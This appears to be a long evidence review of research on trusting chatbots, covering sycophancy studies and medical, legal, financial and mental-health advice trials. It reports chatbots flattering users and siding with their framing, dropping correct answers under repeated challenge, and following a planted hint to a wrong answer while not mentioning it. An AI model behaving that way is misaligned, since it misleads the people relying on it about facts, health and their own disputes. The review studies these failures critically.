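Developers have less reason to reduce sycophancy if people like it. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled versions of a chatbot, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one rather than the neutral or the challenging one. They tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

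Naveed and Fain compared what users like with how well a chatbot sticks to the truth. They used instructions to make GPT-5.4-mini more or less agreeable, then repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions.

| Version of the chatbot | Accuracy on general knowledge, no pressure | Accuracy after repeated challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| No added instruction | 54.3% | 59.6% |
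| Told to be mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Told to be strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The two columns come from different sets of questions, so comparisons are much more meaningful within a column than across them. The instructions hardly changed how well the model answered when nobody challenged it, but they greatly affected whether it stood by a correct answer when challenged.

Then 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, they rated the ordinary version higher, at 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, compared with 3.76 and 3.73 for the version told to put accuracy first. The ratings and the accuracy scores came from different tasks, so they don't prove that people prefer wrong answers. The instructions may also have changed the chatbot's tone, and people may have disliked the way it disagreed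 rather than the disagreement itself. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about judging a chatbot by how satisfied you feel.

People appear to like about as much agreement as chatbots already give them. Naveed and Fain found that neither sycophantic version of a chatbot earned significantly higher ratings than the ordinary one. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. If people do prefer the current level of agreement, developers have little commercial reason to increase or reduce it.

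### Whether newer models agree less

Cheng and colleagues tested models that are now several generations old, and developers have worked on the problem since. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on artificial conversations about relationships in which users pushed back or gave a lot of one-sided detail. It then had the new model continue real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6.

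This was a hard test because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has apparently already said. But so much else changes between models that Anthropic can't say how much the new training contributed. A Claude model also graded the practice conversations, so Opus 4.7 may have improved most in the ways Claude can recognise.

*Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study by Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), also found GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 less sycophantic than the older GPT-4o. Conlon and Schwardmann, however, sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend over time.

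The researchers measured different things, which may explain some of the disagreement. Dubois and colleagues scored flattery, excessive agreement and similar habits, while Conlon and Schwardmann counted arguments for and against the user's leaning. A developer could remove "What a great question!" from a model's replies and leave the choice of arguments as one-sided as before. Naveed and Fain found something similar when they compared their mildly and strongly sycophantic versions. Both validated users in 94% of replies to a set of personal and social questions, but the mild version accepted the user's framing in 59% of replies and the strong version in 72%. Even with no added instruction, GPT-5.4-mini accepted the framing in half of its replies.

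Some newer models have probably improved, then, but a user can't conclude from a less gushing tone that hers is one of them.

### What a chatbot's approval is worth

Suppose a chatbot approves of 90% of users who were in the right and 51% of users who were in the wrong. The 51% is the rate from the Reddit posts, and the 90% is made up. If a user thinks she is equally likely to be right or wrong, the chatbot's approval should raise her estimate that she is right from 50% to only 64% (0.90 divided by the sum of 0.90 and 0.51). Its disapproval should lower her estimate to 17% (0.10 divided by the sum of 0.10 and 0.49).

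Criticism from a chatbot like this deserves much more weight than praise. If it approved of everyone, she would learn nothing from its praise. But the calculation holds only if she hasn't asked for criticism. A chatbot told to find fault will find some in almost anyone, so she would then learn just as little from its criticism.

### Asking in a way that invites less agreement

The best-tested method is to ask a question instead of stating a view. Dubois and colleagues wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into matching statements. Models showed almost no sycophancy when answering the questions. They showed more when responding to plain statements, still more when the statement began "I believe", and the most when it began "I am convinced". Having a model rewrite a statement as a question before answering reduced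 sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

So the woman might ask "What should someone weigh up before leaving a partner?" instead of writing that she is convinced she should go. The tests of this method used single sentences with no follow-up, and models did all the grading. The method may help her less than it did in the tests, because once she has described two years of arguments, the chatbot can probably tell what she thinks, however she phrases the question.

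Someone asking a chatbot about a dispute could try to hide which side is hers by calling the two people A and B. Dubois and colleagues tested a weaker version of this, replacing "I believe" with "the user believes", and it helped only slightly. That wording still showed whose opinion it was, so a fully anonymous account might work better, but they didn't test one.

She could also tell the story twice in separate conversations, once as herself and once as her partner. Naveed and Fain did this with 1,591 disputes. With no added instruction, GPT-5.4-mini told both narrators they weren't at fault in 24.6% of cases. Telling it to put accuracy before agreement, which helped a great deal with facts, helped much less here, lowering the figure to 19.4%.

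She can use this test without knowing who was right. If the chatbot sides with whoever is telling the story, she can disregard its verdict. If it reaches the same verdict both times, it has passed one test, but she wrote both accounts and may have told her partner's side badly. She should also turn off any memory of earlier conversations, or the chatbot may recognise the dispute.

There is only indirect evidence that asking for the other person's case helps. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which may be part of why people who read them were less willing to make amends. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people moved further from their first leaning when the chatbot had raised a larger share of opposing arguments, although this was a correlation. A chatbot will produce a case for her partner whether or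 not he has a good one, so she learns little from getting one. She should look for a point that she recognises as true and had left out, such as the night shifts.

If a user disputes an answer and the chatbot changes it, she should check whether she supplied a new fact or only repeated her objection. If she only repeated it, the new answer is no better supported than the old one.

None of these studies measured whether people who asked in these ways handled their conflicts any better. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that users can solve the problem by themselves, since so many choose the sycophantic chatbot when they have the option. Knowing about the problem may not be enough either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a trial with 2,800 people, warnings changed how participants saw a sycophantic chatbot but not how much it influenced them.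 So she will probably do better to change her question than to read a flattering answer and try to allow for it.

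## Relying on health, legal and financial answers

A doctor can usually tell whether a chatbot has judged a rash correctly, and a solicitor whether it has read a lease correctly, but the person who asked often can't. Unlike advice about leaving a partner, these answers can be judged against a standard, so researchers can ask professionals to mark a few hundred and publish an error rate. A user who can't check her own answer can use that rate to decide how far to trust it. The rate will mislead her, though, if she asks her questions very differently from the researchers, or if she misunderstands a correct answer.

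### Telling good medical answers from bad

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), later published in *NEJM AI*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested how well lay people judge medical answers. They had GPT-3, a language model from 2020, answer 150 patient questions that doctors had already answered on HealthTap, a telemedicine site. Four physicians rated 56% of the model's answers as high accuracy and 44% as low. About 300 people then each read ten answers, some from doctors and some from the model.

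Ninety-eight people guessed who had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. A separate group of 96 rated the answers without knowing the source.

| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (out of 5) | Inclination to follow the advice (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
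| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The good AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' answers for validity and trustworthiness, and the poor ones scored about the same as the doctors'. The differences in the last column were not significant.

If judging an answer valid means accepting it, these readers would have rejected 13% of the poor AI answers and 5% of the good ones. Only about 56% of the GPT-3 answers were good, so accepting them all would have been correct 56% of the time. The readers' judgment would have raised that slightly, to 59%. With a model that was right 90% of the time, readers with the same judgment would decide correctly 87% of the time. That is worse than accepting everything, because they would reject more good answers than poor ones.

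The readers may have judged the answers better than this implies. An answer counted as low accuracy if three of the four physicians marked it "maybe", even if none marked it wrong. Those physicians apparently knew that AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's and the doctors'. Some of the doctors' answers were hurried and full of typing errors, which may be why participants found them harder to understand.

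A small study of newer models found a similar gap between lay people and physicians. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 30 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five physicians, who didn't know which model had written which answer, rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy, completeness and advice on urgency. Ten lay people rated all three models favourably and about equally. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered most accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to follow.

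But the two groups rated different qualities. The lay people scored how readable, trustworthy and actionable the answers were, and three answers can be equally readable without being equally accurate. The researchers also capped the length of Claude's answers, which may have lowered its completeness scores. With so few raters, the study only weakly supports the larger one.

### How people lost the right diagnosis

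*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published by Bean, Payne and colleagues in February 2026, reports a trial in which people used a chatbot to decide how to respond to medical scenarios. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

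The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of three chatbots or to a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. All participants played the patient.

| How often a relevant condition came up | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model received the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
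| When a participant described the case to the model | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Much of the first drop came from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot could reply. The models made mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

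The second drop came after the models had already suggested the right condition. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant, and participants listed 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant. Participants were therefore hardly better than chance at picking out the relevant suggestions.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did about equally badly at deciding what to do about the symptoms, and only 43% of all responses were right. Better communication could have improved those decisions only to a limited extent, because the models working alone chose the right action in just 56.3% of cases.

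None of the participants was describing their own illness. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully and read the reply more carefully, or might be too frightened to do either. The trial ran from August to October 2024, so the models are several generations old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users would benefit. When they repeated the trial with language models playing the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on particular scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. A developer who tested a new model only on simulated patients could easily miss the problem.

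### Chatbots that ask the questions

Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, tested whether a chatbot can do the same. The researchers, who worked at Google, randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five chatbots built on the company's Gemini model. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions, and their accuracy averaged about 28% higher. (An answer counted as accurate if the right diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five.)

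Clinicians read the chatbot conversations of 517 people who had reported a diagnosis from another health professional, then wrote their own lists of possible diagnoses. The AI's lists were significantly more accurate than the clinicians' (odds ratio 2.56), and independent raters ranked the AI's list best of three more than half the time.

This is better evidence than a test on invented patients, because people described their own symptoms. But the clinicians had only a transcript, so they couldn't examine the patient or ask their own questions. The results suggest a remedy for the first drop in Bean and colleagues' trial, but they cover only what the chatbot concluded, not whether users took in the right diagnosis or acted on it.

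In a smaller study at one hospital, a Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients while physicians watched every chat. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the physicians never had to stop a chat for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to up to six of them. With only 98 chats, the true rate of safety stops could be as high as about 3%. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it.

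Evidence on what people do afterwards is scarcer. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that studies of self-triage relied largely on what people said they intended to do. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises one exception, in which Cotte and colleagues studied patients' intentions and actual care after they had used an AI symptom-assessment platform. Patients became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. However, the platform may not have been a chatbot, and a tool with a fixed set of questions would avoid some of the problems that Bean and colleagues found.

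### Judging how urgent a problem is

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triage sends someone to care too late, and over-triage sends them sooner than they need. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, partly to help people judge how soon to see a clinician. Within weeks, the company reported about 40 million daily users, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

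Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health that same month in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 descriptions of patients, half with only symptoms and history and half with added findings such as laboratory results. They collected 960 responses by presenting each description in 16 versions, which differed in details such as the patient's race or whether a friend played down the symptoms. Three physicians had decided whether each patient should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department immediately.

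ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases, mostly by one level, and sent none of them to an emergency department. The over-triage rate for non-urgent cases was 95% when it was given only symptoms and 34% when it was also given test results or other findings.

The 52% comes from only four descriptions of two conditions, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood when the body lacks insulin). The researchers tested four textbook emergencies separately.

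| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma | 32 | 28 (88%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 (16%) |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |

Pooling all the rows would give a rate of 17%, so the choice of emergencies heavily affects the headline figure, which is much too high for the textbook cases and much too low for the asthma case. ChatGPT Health's answer in the asthma case mentioned an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but followed it with the reasoning that he could still speak in full sentences. One reviewer also pointed out in the study's *Peer Review File* that the 16 variations mostly made little difference, so the 960 responses were not equivalent to 960 separate tests.

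In the same test, a safety banner linking to a US crisis line appeared for only 4 of 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts. It appeared more reliably for someone who had not thought of a method than for people who had.

An OpenAI spokesperson objected that people are meant to ask follow-up questions and give more context, whereas the researchers' test allowed only one response, according to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health 'Under-Triaged' Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*. Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". This disclaimer is a weak defence for a product that advises people on how soon to see a clinician, but the objection about follow-up questions is more serious.

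Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much the format mattered. The original instructions required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters without asking questions. The researchers gave the same descriptions to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the four emergency descriptions, the models under-triaged 17% of the time under the original instructions. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the descriptions as a patient might and let the models answer freely, but was 21% when the models had to answer the rewritten descriptions with a single letter.

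All the free answers that counted as under-triage still advised the patient to see someone the same day. For ketoacidosis symptoms, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, and to go to an emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. A physician who reviewed a sample considered this advice safe, and disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department. The researchers didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, and they couldn't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored. But their results are a good reason not to read the 52% as the share of real emergencies a chatbot would miss.

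Conditional advice still leaves the last step to the patient. If she has no ketone meter, she has to notice that lacking one is a reason to go to hospital. Many people in Bean and colleagues' trial failed to pick out the most important part of a reply, so advice that a physician rates as safe may be less safe when a worried person skims it.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, July 2026) reports a later test in which three chatbots answered, in their own words, 150 questions about breathing and lung problems. Respiratory physicians compared the answers with a range of acceptable advice.

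| Chatbot | Clinically acceptable answers | Under-triage of the 50 high-risk questions | Consistent when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88.0% | 8% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.3% | 16% | 89.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 74.0% | 22% | 84.7% |

These rates are well below 52%, but the questions were different, so the difference doesn't measure how much chatbots improved between January and July. Xiao and colleagues also deliberately included far more emergencies than users normally ask about. OpenAI's product may also have changed, since CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* reports that the company has announced a new service, Health in ChatGPT.

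A user can't identify the dangerous answers from a chatbot's stated confidence. ChatGPT Health reported an average confidence of 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and the difference was no longer significant once Ramaswamy and colleagues adjusted for case difficulty. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings, including those for all 23 emergencies whose urgency they underestimated.

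What a user adds to a description of her symptoms can also affect the advice. In borderline cases, a comment from family or friends about how serious the symptoms were raised from 3% to 13% the share of responses in which ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation, though most of the new recommendations were still acceptable. Afolabi and colleagues added a more direct hint to 100 medical exam questions, saying that a wrong option was correct. The three models they tested chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and two of them almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Someone who writes "my sister thinks it's only indigestion" may therefore get a more reassuring answer than if she had listed only her symptoms.

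### Doctors who use AI

If a patient takes a chatbot's answer to a doctor, the doctor needs to be able to tell whether it is right. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw answers with citations from an AI system called CORA and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

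Physicians were much more likely to change their answer when a citation seemed to support CORA's, whether CORA was right or wrong. When the physician had been wrong and CORA was right, the physician adopted its answer 77% of the time if a citation seemed to support it and 34% of the time if none did. When the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician abandoned the right answer in 15 of 23 cases with an apparently supportive citation and in 2 of 25 without one.

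The physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the answer. Those already inclined to change their minds may have been more likely to see support, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. But physicians have far more training in reading medical evidence than most patients, and they still often accepted a wrong answer when a source seemed to support it.

Bean and colleagues cite two other studies that found smaller benefits from AI assistance. In one, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it. In the other, physicians with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than those without. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it, so experts, too, can fail to benefit from a correct answer.

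A patient should ask her doctor to assess her symptoms before she shows him the chatbot's answer. If he has already seen that answer, or has put the same question to a similar system, his opinion is a less independent check than it seems.

### Legal and financial advice

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on legal advice with a total of 288 lay people. When participants didn't know who had written the advice, they were more willing to act on a language model's than on a lawyer's. In the third experiment, participants could tell the two apart more often than chance, unlike those in Shekar and colleagues' study of medical answers. But recognising a chatbot's style doesn't tell people whether the advice is legally correct, and their willingness to act on it doesn't show that it was better than the lawyer's.

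Answers from specialised tools still need checking. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) found that AI research tools sold to lawyers by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The hallucinations included false statements about the law and claims that the cited source did not support. The tools have probably improved since, but lawyers using the versions tested needed to read the cases themselves.

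Law also differs from medicine in that a correct answer for one country may be wrong in another. Even in Bean and colleagues' medical trial, a chatbot recommended the Australian emergency number to a UK resident. A tenant given another country's notice period would find the error much harder to spot, because the wrong period would look as plausible as the right one.

Good financial advice depends on what the adviser knows about the client. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, had 64 people discuss investments with chatbots in a laboratory. The chatbots often matched human advisers at finding out what a person wanted, but struggled when those wishes conflicted. When they misunderstood someone's preferences, their advice had little effect or steered the person towards unsuitable investments. Participants didn't seem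 to notice differences in the quality of the advice. They trusted a chatbot given an extroverted personality more, and were more satisfied with it, even though it gave worse advice.

This was a small study of older models, and Conlon and Schwardmann's more favourable results came partly from financial tasks. But their participants could describe the whole problem to the chatbot, whereas someone asking about her pension can't if she doesn't know that an old employer's scheme matters.

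PBS News' *When managing your money, take a chatbot's 'confidence'* (2026) reports that 19% of 2,000 US adults surveyed in 2025 said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. This is weak evidence about the quality of the advice, because the figure leaves out anyone who gained and a sensible investment can also lose $100 in a bad month. Pearl.com, which ran the survey, is a professional services platform with an interest in the result.

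### Keeping an expert or a document in the loop

A chatbot can help a user a good deal without making the final judgment. In *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a post for the American Academy of Family Physicians, Lin lists several low-stakes uses, including translating medical jargon, summarising test results and preparing questions for a doctor's visit.

Preparing questions for a doctor is probably the safest of these uses. If the chatbot suggests a pointless question, the doctor can dismiss it in a few seconds. The chatbot may also leave out the question that matters most, so the patient should still describe her symptoms to the doctor in her own words instead of only reading from the list.

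Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a letter can check the explanation against the letter. Suppose a hospital writes to a patient that a scan showed an "incidental finding" and that she should have another scan in six months. The chatbot can explain that the scan picked up something the doctors weren't looking for. She can ask which sentence each part of the explanation comes from, and see whether the letter contains it. If the chatbot adds that such findings are usually harmless, that claim isn't in the letter, so she should keep the appointment and ask the clinic whether the claim applies to her.

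Someone with a legal question can use the chatbot to find the relevant law and then read it herself. If she wants to know whether her landlord can raise the rent in the middle of a fixed term, she should say where she lives and ask for the name and section of the law. She can then open it on the government's site, look for exceptions and check whether it is still in force. She should also read her tenancy agreement, because the answer may depend on a clause she didn't mention. If the two seem to conflict, a housing adviser can answer much faster if she brings both.

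Some parts of a financial answer can be checked. If a chatbot recommends moving a pension and says the transfer is free, the provider's schedule of charges will show whether it is. But a free transfer can still be a bad idea, so a large or irreversible one calls for an adviser who has seen all the saver's accounts.

The trials suggest a few precautions for when she does ask about symptoms. She can say when they began, whether they are getting worse, and what conditions and medicines she already has, without adding her own theory about the cause. She can then ask the chatbot what other information would help, since the chatbots that asked questions did better in Breda and colleagues' trial. None of the trials tested telling users to do these things, so they may help less than the results imply.

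Ramaswamy and colleagues don't think people need to give up AI health tools, but Mount Sinai reports that they advise seeking medical care directly for worsening or concerning symptoms, including chest pain, shortness of breath, a severe allergic reaction or a change in mental state. For thoughts of self-harm, they advise contacting a crisis line (988 in the United States) or going to an emergency department. Someone whose breathing is getting worse should get help even if a chatbot advises waiting, because an unnecessary trip may take up an evening and some money, but a missed emergency could be fatal.

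## Using a chatbot for emotional support and life decisions

Researchers can measure how a chatbot's advice on leaving a partner affects people, even though nobody can mark the advice right or wrong. They can give a chatbot to one large group and something else to a similar group, then see which group is better off some weeks later. From the result, someone thinking of leaving a partner can learn roughly how people tend to fare when they use a chatbot in a similar way, but not whether the advice they received themselves was good.

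### What a trial can measure

Suppose the woman would rate her life at 6 out of 10 in a year's time if she talked to the chatbot about her partner, and at 5 if she didn't. The chatbot's effect on her would be one point, but she will only see one of those ratings. Suppose also that 2,000 people have similar troubles, and researchers toss a coin for each person to decide who gets the chatbot. The two groups should then be similar in every other way, including how unhappy they were at the start. If the people with the chatbot average 6.1 a year later and the people without it average 5.8, the chatbot probably raised ratings by about 0.3 points on average, although nobody can say what it did for any one person.

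Without the coin toss, the comparison would be much weaker, because people who turn to a chatbot for comfort may be lonelier than those who don't. They could end the year less happy even if the chatbot had helped them.

A trial's average effect can hide harm to some users. If a chatbot raised half of its users' scores by two points and lowered the other half's by two, the average effect would be zero. Researchers can partly guard against this by counting how many people in each group got much worse. They also have to choose what to measure. If they measure mood after three weeks, they might count a painful but sensible separation as a failure.

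### One conversation about a personal problem

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a trial at the UK AI Security Institute with 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about that part of their life. Most then discussed a problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants reported what they had done and how they felt.

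The researchers wrote eight versions of the chatbot's instructions, one for each combination of three choices. The instructions either stressed safety or covered it only briefly, called for either specific actions or general advice, and either included or left out the participant's personal details. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of these versions or to a control group, who talked to the chatbot about a hobby or interest instead.

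Of the people who discussed a personal problem, 75.6% later said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Including personal details raised this rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the other two choices made no clear difference. The chatbot also made suggestions about hobbies, and 59.5% of the hobby group said they had followed them. The researchers had told everyone that the advice came from an AI system and should be treated with caution.

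People also followed advice when the stakes were high. Another model graded how consequential the main piece of advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. More than 60% of participants who received high-stakes advice followed it, and the researchers found no sign that people followed it less often than low-stakes advice. Among participants with the most severe problems, 62% followed the chatbot's advice.

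This is worrying, because a bigger possible loss is a reason to check more carefully. But it doesn't prove over-reliance, since nobody could say which advice was wrong. Advice to tell a partner about a hidden debt, for example, has high stakes but may be sensible. Luettgau and colleagues also note that most participants brought relatively low-stakes issues, so the trial is only weak evidence about decisions as big as a divorce.

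The researchers combined ten questionnaires and mood scales into one well-being score. Just after the conversation, the change in this score was 0.09 lower for people who had discussed a personal problem than for those who had discussed a hobby. This small gap could mean either that talking about a problem lowered people's spirits or that talking about a hobby raised them. Two to three weeks later, the gap had shrunk to 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. The advice doesn't seem to have made a subgroup much worse, since about 6% to 8% of people in each group moved into the clinical range on short questionnaires for depression or anxiety.

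People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't. But the same was true in the hobby group, so people who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

The trial found no lasting benefit, but because both groups talked to a chatbot, it can't show whether a chatbot's advice is better than no advice or than a talk with a friend. Three weeks is also too short to see the benefits of most career changes. Still, three-quarters of people acted on advice about their problems and ended up, on average, no happier than people who had talked about their hobbies.

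The advice was rarely harmful by the researchers' standard. A filter checked every message before the participant saw it and replaced any that it classed as harmful. Only 0.09% of messages were potentially harmful, and without the filter 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. But the researchers reviewed only the messages that the filter had flagged, so these figures exclude any harmful messages it missed. They had trained the filter on examples rated by clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors. These raters showed only slight to fair agreement with each other, and the researchers then dropped the least consistent raters and the most disputed examples. Such disagreement is to be expected if single pieces of advice are hard to judge.

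The trial has other limits, most of which Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge. Participants self-reported whether they had followed the advice, and some may have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted that answer. Each person had one conversation, whereas the most alarming cases have involved long and intensive use. The participants were a general sample rather than people in crisis. The researchers also used a filter that ordinary users don't have.

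### Chatbots designed for therapy

Chatbots designed for therapy have looked more useful in some trials. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College had developed. The trial randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot or join a waiting list. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), symptoms of all three conditions fell more among people using Therabot than among those on the waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) adds that users said they could trust Therabot about as much as a mental health professional, but this is much weaker evidence that it helps than the fall in symptoms.

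Flourish is an app for people who aren't necessarily ill, with a chatbot that suggests activities such as keeping a journal, walking in nature or paying someone a compliment. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three US colleges to use the app for six weeks or to wait. By the end, students with the app scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than the others on self-reported positive feelings. They also gained more in their sense of belonging, and their loneliness fell faster. Their depression, anxiety and stress didn't change significantly. Most of the favourable results only just reached statistical significance. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third owns shares in it.

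*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT and with no chatbot in a three-week trial of 147 people. Compared with no chatbot, both chatbots reduced scores on one standard depression questionnaire by nearly half a standard deviation. Neither had a significant effect on a second depression scale, on anxiety or on well-being. The therapy chatbot did no better than ChatGPT, but only 39% of its users completed all nine sessions, and a trial this small could easily have missed a moderate difference.

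| Trial | Participants | Alternative to the chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinz and colleagues | 210 adults with or at risk of a disorder | Waiting list | Fewer symptoms |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 students | Waiting list | More positive feelings, no clear change in depression or anxiety |
| Kuta and colleagues | 147 adults not in psychiatric treatment | No chatbot | Lower scores on one of two depression scales |
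| The same trial | The same people | Ordinary ChatGPT instead of a therapy chatbot | No clear difference |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 UK adults | Talking to a chatbot about a hobby | No lasting difference in well-being |

In these trials, chatbots showed a larger benefit when compared with a waiting list or nothing than when compared with another conversation. Someone on a waiting list knows that she isn't getting help yet, while someone with an app expects to feel better and has a reason to think about her mood several times a week. A trial with a waiting list counts these differences as part of the chatbot's effect. That may be reasonable for a user whose only alternative is no help, but it doesn't show that the therapy techniques caused the improvement.

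The trials also differed in who took part and what they did. People with depression have more room to improve than a cross-section of the public, and several weeks of sessions may help more than 20 minutes. Flourish encourages users to do things with other people, which may be why they felt less lonely. A single score for general well-being could miss a change in one symptom.

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* pools trials of chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. The chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations across ten studies with 1,301 people, but had almost no effect on anxiety (0.03) across eight studies with 1,161 people. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, describes another review that found a modest reduction in depressive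 symptoms, but the trials were too weak to show whether the technology itself caused it.

There is less evidence of lasting benefit. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites an analysis of 32 trials that found short-term effects on depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones. Most of those trials didn't follow people beyond eight weeks. In *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, Yesil (2026) reports a longer trial in which access to a chatbot didn't reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers over a year. But Zijtregtop, in *Can AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Improve Well-Being*, describes evidence from Mexico that an app can produce lasting improvements in well-being.

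A chatbot may be most useful as part of a treatment that already works. Internet-based CBT with a therapist's support is an established treatment for social anxiety, but it takes therapists' time. Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) reports that social anxiety fell almost as much when an AI system gave feedback as when a therapist did, although participants had expected the therapist to help more.

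### Advice from machines and from people

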